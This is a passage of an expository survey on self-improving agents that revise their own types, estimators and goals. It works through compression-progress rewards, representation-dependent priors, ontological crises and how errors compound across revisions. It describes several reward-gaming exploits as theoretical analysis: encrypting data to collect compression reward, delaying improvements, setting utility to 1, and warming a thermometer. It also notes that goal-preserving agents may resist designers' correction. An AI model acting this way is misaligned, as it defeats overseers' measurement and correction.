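Zenil and colleagues argue that code length can also mislead in this role, because an estimator may predict the next symbol well without finding the process behind the data. They favour estimators based on algorithmic probability:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that outputs x.

Short programs contribute most to m(x), and −log₂ m(x) equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) up to a constant. No program can compute m exactly. The Coding Theorem Method approximates it by running large numbers of small programs and counting how often each output appears. The Block Decomposition Method extends this to longer strings by cutting them into blocks and adding up the blocks' estimated complexities, with only a small amount added for repeats. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the Coding Theorem Method depends on the chosen machine and time limit,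 and that the Block Decomposition Method can miss patterns that cross from one block to another.

In one test, each method received 16 bits from a hidden mechanism and had to predict the next 64. The test used 48 mechanisms drawn from a list of 11,250. A small neural network (a transformer) and context-tree weighting, a standard statistical compressor, had only the 16 bits. The other methods could also search the list for mechanisms that fitted those bits.

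| Method | Correct among the next 64 bits | Log loss on the next bit | Mechanisms recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | 54.4% | 6.89 | 0% |
| context-tree weighting | 53.8% | 0.81 | 2.1% |
| fitting mechanisms, weighted equally | 74.8% | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| fitting mechanisms, weighted by program length | 65.4% | 1.81 | 10.4% |
| fitting mechanisms, weighted by block decomposition | 64.3% | 6.00 | 27.1% |

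Context-tree weighting had a far lower loss than the transformer but predicted the longer continuation no better. This supports the claim that an estimator can code the next bit better without modelling the mechanism better. The case for algorithmic probability is weaker, because equal weights beat program-length weights on all three measures. The benefit therefore came from having the right answer on the list, not from favouring short programs. The sensor agent should score forecasts at the range it needs. To predict tomorrow's temperatures, for example, it should compare the code lengths that today's forecasts give to tomorrow's readings.

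Program search also has no special power over pseudorandom data, since the agent would still have to find the secret seed.

A more useful idea in the same work concerns mixtures. If an estimator M averages several others and gives estimator c the weight w, then M's probability for any record is at least w times c's. M's total code length can therefore exceed c's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the record. With a weight of 0.10, the limit is 3.32 bits. Zenil and colleagues applied this limit to 26 language models of up to 35 billion parameters, which predicted streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. After 24 digits, every model's code length on its worst stream was over the limit, exceeding the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's by at least 4.5 bits and by a median of 36.5. For the three models closest to the limit, the gap levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits over 256 digits, so they may behave like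 mixtures that give the rule a weight below 0.10. The comparison ignores any probability that the models gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model.

The sensor agent could avoid the risk of choosing between its old and new estimators by mixing their forecasts. If it gives them equal weight at the start, its total code length will be at most one bit longer than the better estimator's, provided that both assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes. Running both takes more computing time, but once one has predicted much worse than the other, its weight becomes negligible and the agent can drop it.

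### Rewarding compression progress

A self-improving agent also has to decide where to look for improvements. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding it for each saving in code length. If h is the history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs for it, then

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both compressors must encode the same history, because if the new one had easier data, the agent could appear to make progress when only the data had changed. The basic version of C is the length of a program that reproduces the whole history, so a compressor gains nothing by storing the readings inside itself. Another version adds the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time lowers C by as much as shortening the program by one bit.

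A sensor agent that discovers after 10,000 readings that they are all even saves 10,000 bits, minus perhaps 40 for defining the new type. It gets no further reward for this discovery, however useful the type remains. Schmidhuber wants this because it makes the agent look for something else to discover. An agent with a camera in a dark room soon stops getting rewards, since its input is already fully compressed. It also gets no reward for watching white noise, which no compressor can shorten, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching the noise indefinitely.

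The reward measures past progress, but the agent needs to guess where future progress lies. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies when past progress predicts future progress. A related paper, *Position Paper about Interestingness preprint*, concludes that past progress can be a valid guide, but that this depends heavily on what kinds of objects the world contains.

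Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent in realistic worlds, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. When he proposed compression gains as a goal for AI in a 2009 talk, Yudkowsky replied that the best way to earn the reward would be to build a machine that encrypts a regular stream and later reveals the key. A million encrypted 1s look like a million bits of noise. Once the agent has the 128-bit key, it can compress them to a few hundred bits and collect nearly a million bits of reward. It can repeat this with new keys as often as it likes without learning anything about the rest of the world.

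An agent that edits its own estimator can raise its reward even more easily by delaying an improvement. If the sensor agent finds the type of even numbers after 10,000 readings but waits until 20,000 to install it, it earns about twice the reward. It could also remove the type, losing 10,000 bits of reward, and gain 20,000 by restoring it 10,000 readings later. In Schmidhuber's design, the part that chooses actions cannot do this directly because a separate algorithm improves the compressor, but the sensor agent has no such separation.

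Sequential scoring removes the incentive to wait, because each reading's code length is fixed when the reading arrives and later improvements to the estimator don't reduce it. But an agent that used this score to choose what to observe would prefer a dark room, where every reading is predictable and so has a short code. It is safer to use sequential code length to choose between estimators, and a measure of progress only to choose what to observe.

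## What stops being comparable when the types change?

Code length ranks two estimators fairly only if both predict over the same set of outcomes. When the sensor agent changes its types, it often changes what counts as an outcome too, so its code lengths can rise or fall even though its predictions are no better or worse. The agent also stated its starting probabilities and goals in the old types, so it cannot simply carry them over.

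### Entropy after outcomes merge

An agent rewarded for low entropy could reduce the entropy it measures for a fair die from 2.585 bits per roll to 1 bit by recording only whether each number was odd or even.

If f sorts outcomes into classes, then

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the class, and the second is the average uncertainty about the outcome once the class is known. For the die, the second term is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, because each class contains three equally likely numbers. The agent can correct its reward by adding the bits needed to identify the outcome within its class to the penalty for every coarse forecast. The penalty for forecasting "odd or even" is then 1 bit for the class plus 1.585 bits for the number, so the agent gains no reward by forgetting the distinctions between numbers.

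Counting the bits needed to specify the number within its class also shows how much a coarse type loses when the die is loaded. Suppose 6 comes up half the time and each other number a tenth of the time, so the entropy is 2.161 bits. An agent that records only odd or even will learn that 70% of rolls are even, and will need an average of 0.881 bits to encode the class. It knows nothing about the numbers within a class, so it spreads its forecast evenly over them and needs another 1.585 bits to encode the number. The total is 2.466 bits per roll, which is 0.305 more than the entropy, because the coarse types cannot express that 6 is more common than the other even numbers.

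To apply the charge, the agent needs a common set of raw outcomes that both sets of types sort into classes. Suppose one version of an agent records a fair die as odd or even, and another records it as low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Each reports 1 bit per roll. If someone kept the raw rolls, both versions need 2.585 bits to encode each one. If only the two sets of records survive, the agent can combine them into four classes, {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}, which have 1.918 bits of entropy. It can then compare forecasts of those classes, but it can't tell 1 from 3 or 4 from 6.

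Finer types cause the opposite error. If the sensor agent gets a sensor that reports tenths of a degree, its entropy estimate may rise by as much as log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even though its forecasts are as good as before. The agent can add up the new probabilities for the ten tenths in each degree and score the totals against whole degrees, which both sensors can report.

With continuous quantities, even a change of units alters the figure. The usual formula replaces the sum in Shannon's definition with an integral over a probability density:

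h(X) = ∫ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) dx.

If Y = aX + b, then h(Y) = h(X) + log₂|a|. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8, which adds 0.85 bits. Measuring in thousands of degrees subtracts 9.97 bits. The value of h can also be negative. A temperature spread evenly over half a degree Celsius has h = −1. An agent minimising h could lower it indefinitely by choosing larger and larger units.

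A change of units doesn't affect the difference between two estimators' code lengths, because it changes both densities by the same factor at each point. The agent can therefore say that one estimator beats another by 0.3 bits per reading, but it can't give an absolute code length for either until it fixes the precision of the readings.

### Starting probabilities depend on the vocabulary

An agent needs probabilities before it has data. Under the principle of maximum entropy, it chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits what it knows. If it knows nothing, that distribution gives each of its types the same probability. With the types "red", "blue" and "green", it gives red a probability of 1/3, but with "red" and "not red" it gives red 1/2, although it knows no more about the object.

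Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives further examples. If the only word is "colourful", maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" instead means "red or blue or green", and the language treats these as three separate statements, each true or false, then seven of the eight combinations make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8. Or suppose an agent knows only that half of all birds fly. If its words are "bird" and "fly", it gives a random thing a 1/2 chance of being a bird. If its words are "bird" and "flying bird", only three of the four combinations are possible, and two of them are birds, so the chance is 2/3.

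A bounded reasoner can move between such answers by thinking alone. In the forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a robot has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime. It proves what it can and uses maximum entropy for the rest. The post works through a smaller case with three statements, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true.

| What the robot has proved so far | Probability of A |
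|---|---|
| nothing | 4/8 |
| at least one of A, B and C is true | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 1/3 |

The last theorem changes the probability of A without mentioning A. The robot only worked out how its types relate to one another, and received no data at any point.

When an agent adds unrelated vocabulary, such as words for the weather, its maximum-entropy answers about birds stay the same. *Measure Selection* (2013) calls this property language independence and contrasts it with representation independence, which maximum entropy lacks. Under representation independence, an answer would stay the same when the agent replaced a statement A with "A₁ or A₂" in a richer language.

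Methods other than maximum entropy also have this problem. Halpern and Koller consider any method for drawing probabilities from limited knowledge, and require that its answers about statements in the old language never change under a conservative extension. They prove that such a method can tell the agent almost nothing beyond what logic already implies. If logic allows a statement's probability to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the method can at most exclude 0 and 1.

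Suppose a method gives the same probability α to every statement about which the agent knows nothing. Then "colourful", "red", "blue" and "green" each get α. If the three colours exclude one another, "red or blue or green" has probability 3α. But that is what "colourful" means, so 3α = α, and α must be 0. The same argument applied to "not colourful" gives 1 − α = 0, which contradicts α = 0.

This result is a problem for the sensor agent, because the changes to its types that it can certify are conservative extensions. The agent can prove that a new definition adds no theorems in the old language, but that doesn't guarantee that its probability estimates will stay the same. Such a definition can still move a probability from 1/2 to 7/8.

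Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent method can treat unrelated statements as independent by default. They conclude that a choice of language carries information about the world, such as which distinctions its designer expected to matter. But sensors often determine an agent's vocabulary, so two agents with different sensors might disagree about the distance to a tree before either has made an observation, and each would change its mind if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller are uneasy about this consequence.

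Halpern and Koller's practical remedy is to choose the new starting probabilities so that they match the old ones on every old statement. If the agent gave "colourful" 1/2 and now distinguishes three colours, it can give each colour 1/6 and leave 1/2 for "not colourful". They prove that the match survives learning if the agent updates by conditioning or by moving to the distribution closest in KL divergence that satisfies the new information. Maximum entropy needs no correction when every old outcome splits into the same number of new ones, as when every whole degree is split into tenths. It does need correction if only the degrees above 30 are split.

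The remedy makes the agent's probabilities depend on its history. An agent that started with two types and later refined them will disagree with one that had the finer types from the start, and neither agent's probabilities are neutral.

Even less stays comparable when quantities are continuous. Suppose the agent knows only that a component in its thermometer has a resistance between 1 and 2 ohms. Spreading its probability evenly over resistance gives a 1/2 chance that the resistance is below 1.5 ohms. The agent could also describe the component by its conductance, which is 1 divided by the resistance and lies between 1/2 and 1. Spreading its probability evenly over conductance gives the same event a 2/3 chance. *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2021) calls the use of maximum entropy on continuous domains "notoriously problematic".

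Landes and colleagues study an intermediate case, a logical language that can name infinitely many objects. One method maximises entropy over statements about the first n objects and lets n grow. The other compares distributions over the whole language and prefers one whose entropy on the first n objects is higher for every large enough n. They conjecture that the methods agree whenever the first gives a valid answer, and they prove this for several kinds of premise. The second method gives no answer for some premises. For example, if the agent knows that some object stands in a relation R to every object, then for every distribution that fits this premise, there is another that also fits and has higher entropy.

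A follow-up paper, *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2022), shows that the order in which a language lists its objects can affect which of two distributions has more entropy. The order doesn't matter in the simplest cases, where the agent can get its answer by spreading probability evenly and then conditioning on what it knows. An agent with a rich logic therefore can't assume that maximum entropy will give it a starting point, let alone one that still works after its types change.

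### The search for a neutral machine

Data can reduce the effect of a poor prior. Suppose two agents have the same two hypotheses, but one gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3. The second agent's total code length will be at most log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, longer than the first's, however much data arrives. When the hypotheses are all possible programs, the extra length depends on the programming language and can be much larger.

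The invariance theorem gives the limit. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest prefix that makes U behave like V. Then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V).

The inequality holds because putting the prefix in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, and that program's length is the sum on the right. Swapping the machines gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities never differ by more than the larger of K_U(V) and K_V(U), neither of which depends on x.

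Either number can be enormous, as an example in Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. We can then build a second machine that prints s when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but s has a complexity of 1 bit on it. If coin tosses supply its input, it prints s more than half the time.

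The sensor agent could likewise redesign its language so that a single symbol stood for its whole year of readings, which take up 4.2 million bits. The term K_U(V) accounts for the information built into the new language. In the earlier example, the second machine can simulate the ordinary one with a one-bit prefix, but the ordinary machine needs a prefix of about a million bits to simulate the second, because that prefix has to contain s.

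The theorem also limits what an agent can gain by revising its language. Describing the new language and then encoding the data in it takes a total length of K_U(V) + K_V(x), which is never below K_U(x). The total therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program in the old language, and the new language can help only by making good programs easier to find.

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the machine by finding a natural probability for each machine. Strange machines are hard for others to imitate, so a random process should seldom produce them. He defined a random walk in which each step feeds one random bit to the current machine. After reading that bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would treat its whole input, so the walk moves to that other machine. The walk takes only steps that lead to universal machines. If the share of time it spent at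 each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be the machine's natural probability. Averaging over machines with these probabilities as weights would then give every string a probability that favoured no particular machine.

The walk does not settle into stable long-run shares. Müller constructed an infinite series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which a walk at Mᵢ reaches Mᵢ₊₁ within i steps with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28.8% chance of following the series forever.

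He found smaller collections of machines for which the walk does settle down, but someone has to choose the collection, and the choice is arbitrary. The output strings of every machine in the collection can be renamed using any one-for-one swap that a program can carry out. The renamed machines simulate one another exactly as before, so they form an equally good collection, but they give different strings the high probabilities. The collection of all universal machines avoids this choice because renaming leaves it unchanged. But each string must then have the same probability as infinitely many others, and since the total can't exceed 1, that probability is zero.

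Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One physicist might encode its state with positions first and another with velocities first. Each encoding assigns a different complexity to the same state, and nothing about the gas favours either. From this he argues that every other attempt to remove the constants must also fail. He has proved this only for his own kind of construction, but his argument is persuasive. His later paper, *Law without law* (2017), fixes an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the bounds between machines.

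Simple renamings change a record's complexity very little. Converting a record from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, changes its complexity by at most the length of the short program that does the conversion. The length of the conversion program matters when the agent has little data or when its new language has a long description.

### What happens to a goal stated in the old types

Suppose the sensor agent also controls a heater and wants to keep the air at 20 degrees. If its new types describe molecules but not temperature, the agent can predict the heater's effects but can't tell which of them it wants. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics and has a goal about the movement of atoms adopts a quantum model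 in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

De Blanc translates the goal by translating states. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states, where each action moves the agent from state to state and each state produces sensor readings. A map φ turns every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map, ψ, goes the other way. The method chooses both maps together:

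1. Take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with ψ. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same in reverse, using the new model to predict what happens in the old one.
3. Measure how far the sensor readings that each model predicts for a state are from those that the other predicts for its translation.
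4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the sum of these gaps, measured by KL divergence, as small as possible.

The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes at first that the corridor has four cells, then learns that there are five. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and treated the middle cell as about equally likely to be either of the old inner cells. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.

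The end cells are easy to match between the two models because the agent can see them. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable guess, but the old goal doesn't determine whether it is right. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is a generous reading of his figures, since the middle cell returns to itself only 28% of the time.

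De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, handles only finite models, and takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers stating the goal only in terms of sensor readings, which the agent keeps when its ontology changes. He rejects this because designers usually care about the world rather than the readings. An agent whose goal was a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could achieve it by holding the thermometer in a cup of warm water.

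The reasoner could also keep the old model alongside the new one and switch between them as needed. *Embedded Agency* calls this multi-level modelling and lists it as an open problem. The two models still need a translation between them, and the successor has to make it for a predecessor that understood less and may have divided the world up wrongly.

### Concepts that survive translation

An agent could avoid some crises by stating its goals in concepts that any reasonable successor can express. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which concepts have this property. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature of a room or the bias of a coin.

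Suppose the sensor agent has thermometers in two corners of a room, with readings X₁ and X₂. Its model explains them with a latent, Λ. Its successor's model may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each model's latent accounts for everything the readings have in common. They call Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

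- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ says nothing further about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either reading is enough to determine Λ without the other.

If Λ is natural, it is a function of whatever latent the successor uses. That latent has to capture everything the two readings share, including Λ, which each reading determines on its own.

The converse also holds. Suppose the agent's latent is a function of every latent that a successor could use. One successor might use X₁ itself as its latent, since nothing about X₁ remains to be explained once X₁ is known, and another might use X₂. The agent's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition, so no weaker condition would give the guarantee.

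Temperature nearly meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known. The bias of a die is another example if the agent treats 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as another. Single rolls would not work as observations, because one roll gives very little information about the bias.

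Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch determines the majority in the first to within 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem guarantees that any latent that fully explains the flips, such as the coin's bias, determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

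Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report "warm" or "cold" and agree 75% of the time, with every combination possible. A constant is the only quantity that can be determined with certainty from each report alone, and a constant can't explain why the reports tend to agree, so no exact natural latent exists. An agent whose goal concerned whatever made these sensors agree would have no guarantee that its successor could express that goal.

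The theorem assumes that the two models make equal predictions, which limits its use for self-improvement. An agent usually changes its types because the new ones predict better, and the theorem does not directly cover readings on which the two models disagree. So the agent has to find a part of the world that the old model already predicted correctly and look for natural latents there. Both versions must also divide that part into the same two observations. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the successor still has to find it.

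### When an agent keeps its goals

A successor that can express the old goal might still prefer another. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change either their utility function or their policy. In one example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

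| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge later events | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the one it will have by then | its present one | sets its utility to 1 |
| ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident |
| realistic | its present one | the one it will have by then | makes only harmless changes |

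Like a Gödel machine, the realistic agent judges a new utility function by its present one, so it leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then whatever changes it makes to itself, every action it later takes is worth as much, by the original utility function, as the action the original policy would have taken. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent need not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their result also covers changes the agent makes when it is indifferent.

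The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the consequences of each modification and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Its utility function is defined over sequences of actions and observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches. It is also unwelcome when the original goal was wrong, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the agent is still learning its utility function, it may even modify itself to stop learning.

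Everitt and colleagues let the agent change its policy and its utility function, but not its beliefs. An entropy estimator is part of those beliefs, so their theorem does not cover replacing it. The theorem also does not cover a change of types that gives the agent new observations for which the old utility function is undefined. The agent has to fill these gaps before it can rely on the theorem for either revision.

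### Judging types and estimator together

The simplest way to avoid confusion would be to test a change to either the types or the estimator while keeping the other fixed. But some changes to the types and the estimator are worth making only together.

Suppose the temperature stays the same or moves by one degree up or down each minute, each with probability 1/3. A quirk of the hardware makes the sensor send the number with its eight binary digits in reverse order. Temperatures of 21, 22 and 23 arrive as 168, 104 and 232. The agent starts with an estimator that counts how often each number occurs. It considers a new type that puts the digits back in order, and a new estimator that expects each value to be within one of the last and reserves a thousandth of its probability for everything else. If all temperatures are equally common in the long run, the average code lengths, in bits per reading,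 are roughly these:

| | Counting estimator | Estimator that expects small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as sent | 8 | 12.5 |
| Numbers with digits restored | 8 | 1.6 |

The new type alone saves no bits, because relabelling the numbers doesn't change how often they occur, and the definition itself takes bits. The new estimator alone makes the forecasts worse. An agent that tested each change separately would reject both, even though together they save more than 6 bits per reading.

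So the agent has to evaluate each type system together with its estimator, and that evaluation can become circular. If the agent judges the new estimator on outcomes stated in the new types, and judges the new types by the new estimator's uncertainty estimates, it can approve a bad pair. For example, the type "a reading" would pass when paired with an estimator that always predicts it, because the predictions would never be wrong and the estimated uncertainty would be zero. A subtler pair might drop the difference between 20 and 21 degrees. That difference would be missing from the new estimator's data, so the estimator couldn't find any pattern in it, and the agent would conclude that it had lost nothing.

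The agent can avoid this circularity by keeping a record of the raw readings and using a fixed, old program to score forecasts of them. Any proposed pair must include a converter that turns beliefs expressed in its types into probabilities for the next raw number from 0 to 255. The old program computes each reading's code length from a forecast made before that reading could influence it. It then adds the length of the new types, estimator and converter, written in the old language, so that the agent can't hide the data in a new symbol. All four combinations in the table above predict the same raw numbers, so the agent can compare them. The pair that predicts only "a reading" has a code length of the full 8 bits per reading. A year of readings fits in about half a megabyte, so the agent can easily store them.

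The yardstick also partly allows for useful forgetting. If the last digit of every reading is pure noise, no pair can predict it, so it adds the same number of bits to every pair's score and doesn't affect the comparison. But if the last digit follows a pattern irrelevant to the agent's aims, a pair that learns the pattern will score better, because a bit saved on a hardware quirk counts as much as a bit saved on a fire warning.

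There are also revisions that the agent can't evaluate with the yardstick. Suppose it adds a camera. It can measure how much the camera improves temperature forecasts, but it can't test whether its new types describe the images well, because the old record contains no images. The record also lacks any information that the old sensor rounded away, and no later type can recover it.

Two models can also predict every raw reading equally well but imply different causes for those readings. They would get the same score, but a goal stated in terms of one might not translate into the other. For the heater, the agent would need something like de Blanc's maps or a natural latent in addition to the score. The readings also can't show that a stronger logic is consistent, or that a new axiom about programs that never halt is true.

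The yardstick also depends on a choice of types. Someone decided that the raw outcomes would be 256 numbers, that each bit of loss would count equally and that a particular old language would determine how heavily new definitions are penalised. Müller's result leaves little hope of finding a neutral language for this. If the agent wants to replace the yardstick, it can use the old one to check every change that passes under the new one, but this favours whatever the old one already measures. The alternative is to evaluate the new yardstick by its own standard, which brings back the circularity.

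## Do small errors grow over a long series of revisions?

Suppose only one in a thousand of the revisions the sensor agent approves does harm. If the errors are independent, the chance that a thousand revisions include no harmful one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The agent therefore has about a 63% chance of making at least one harmful revision.

### When errors depend on one another

The average number of harmful revisions in this example is still one if the errors cluster, but clustering lowers the chance that an agent makes any. Suppose one agent in ten starts with a bad type that raises its error rate to 1%, while the other nine never err. The chance that an agent makes any harmful revision falls to 10%, but an agent with the bad type makes about ten. If errors instead spread out, perhaps because an agent becomes more careful after each one, the chance of at least one rises above 63% for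 the same average.

Errors in self-modification can cause further errors, since each update changes the agent that generates later modifications (*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, 2026). Suppose each harmful revision adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of all later ones. The chance of at least one harmful revision is still 63%, because the error rate doesn't change until the first error, but the average number of harmful revisions rises from 1 to about 1.7.

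Language models show this kind of dependence within a single task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early mistake, such as omitting a filter, and then reuse the result as if it were correct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth step. Larger models did not resist the effect, but models trained to reason before answering did.

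Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor at checking one another. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave 55 software problems to 30 agents built on one family of models. The agents failed about 36% of the problems on average. At least half of them failed together on 42% of the problems, and all 30 failed together on at least one. If their failures had been independent, at least half would have failed together on fewer than a tenth of the problems.

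Dependence can also help. A sensor agent that scores its forecasts against the raw readings will notice a bad estimator and replace it, so the harm lasts only days. The agent can also limit its total risk without assuming independence by giving each revision a share of a fixed error allowance, as *SGM* (2025) does. However, this allowance counts all errors equally, regardless of severity.

Nobody knows how large these effects are for agents that revise themselves many times. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), existing studies do not show how often an agent drifts without an attacker. Most of what is known about long series of revisions comes from theory.

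### How a small misjudgement can hide a large loss

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee that an agent keeps to its original goals holds only if the agent is perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is discounted by a factor of γᵏ, so the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. They compare four imperfections and work out how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards.

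| Imperfection | Meaning of ε | Most the agent can lose, seen from step t |
|---|---|---|
| poor optimisation | how far its initial plan falls short of the best one | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) |
| wrong utility function | error in the reward for any step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| wrong beliefs | error in the probabilities of the next observation | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| too much impatience | not used, since the error is in γ itself | a constant that depends on the true and mistaken γ |

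Only the loss from poor optimisation grows with t. A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The initial plan is within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is therefore at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the initial plan must be within ε = 0.01 of the best possible value, 100. The agent could install a series of policies that earn full reward for 917 steps, or about 15 hours at one step a minute, and nothing afterwards. The loss measured from the start is just under 0.01, so the plan meets the requirement. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the collapse can come after 66 steps, because the agent discounts later rewards more heavily.

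The loss can also come from a rare event. An agent with γ = 0.99 could install a version that fails permanently after one particular observation, if that observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is again about 0.01.

The loss grows exponentially here because of discounting, not because errors cause further errors. If the agent had a finite life and did not discount, a loss at any later step would count in full at the start, so it could never exceed ε. But a bounded agent would then find it much harder to come within ε of the best plan. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case, the designers care about later losses that their agent almost ignores.

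By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has mistaken knowledge evaluates every future version of itself using that same knowledge, and never installs one that it judges to be worse. Its policy at step 10,000 is still the best one according to its original beliefs and utility function, so it does no worse than an agent with the same mistakes that cannot modify itself.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 out of 100, but an error of the same size in beliefs can cause a loss of about 17. This happens, for example, when the agent earns reward only until its first bad observation. If it slightly underestimates the risk of a bad observation at each step, the errors add up over its whole future.

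This result may not hold for an agent that replaces an imperfect entropy estimator, because the agent in the model can rewrite only its policy. If the sensor agent replaces its estimator and judges the next replacement by the new one, its errors can accumulate. For example, if each estimator's probabilities differ from its predecessor's by at most 0.001, they may differ from the original's by 0.1 after a hundred replacements. The agent can avoid this by scoring every estimator on the same raw readings instead of comparing it only with its predecessor.

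Tětek and colleagues study the worst case and do not claim that typical agents deteriorate this fast. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human can correct it. In their main example, restoring the first version would give another 917 good steps.

### When the reachable predictors outrun the data

An agent could also improve its fit to the data with every revision and still lose its grounds for trusting that fit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, separate five kinds of self-modification:

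- **Algorithmic:** how the agent learns from data, such as its update rule.
- **Representational:** which predictors it can express.
- **Architectural:** how information flows between its parts.
- **Substrate:** the kind of computer it runs on, including its memory.
- **Metacognitive:** how it chooses and approves edits.

A new type system is a representational change. A new estimator may be an algorithmic change, if it only searches the same predictors differently, or a representational one, if it can express new predictors.

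They ask when such an agent keeps PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, a standard guarantee. A class of predictors is PAC learnable if, given enough examples, a learner will very probably choose a predictor almost as good as the best in the class. The number of examples may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but the same number must be enough for every possible source of data.

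For yes-or-no predictors, the number of examples needed depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "sound the alarm if the reading is at least k" have dimension 1. A single reading can get either label, depending on k, but no rule sounds the alarm at only the lower of two readings, such as 20 and 25. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d have dimension d + 1. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, and if the dimension is infinite, no number is enough for every source.

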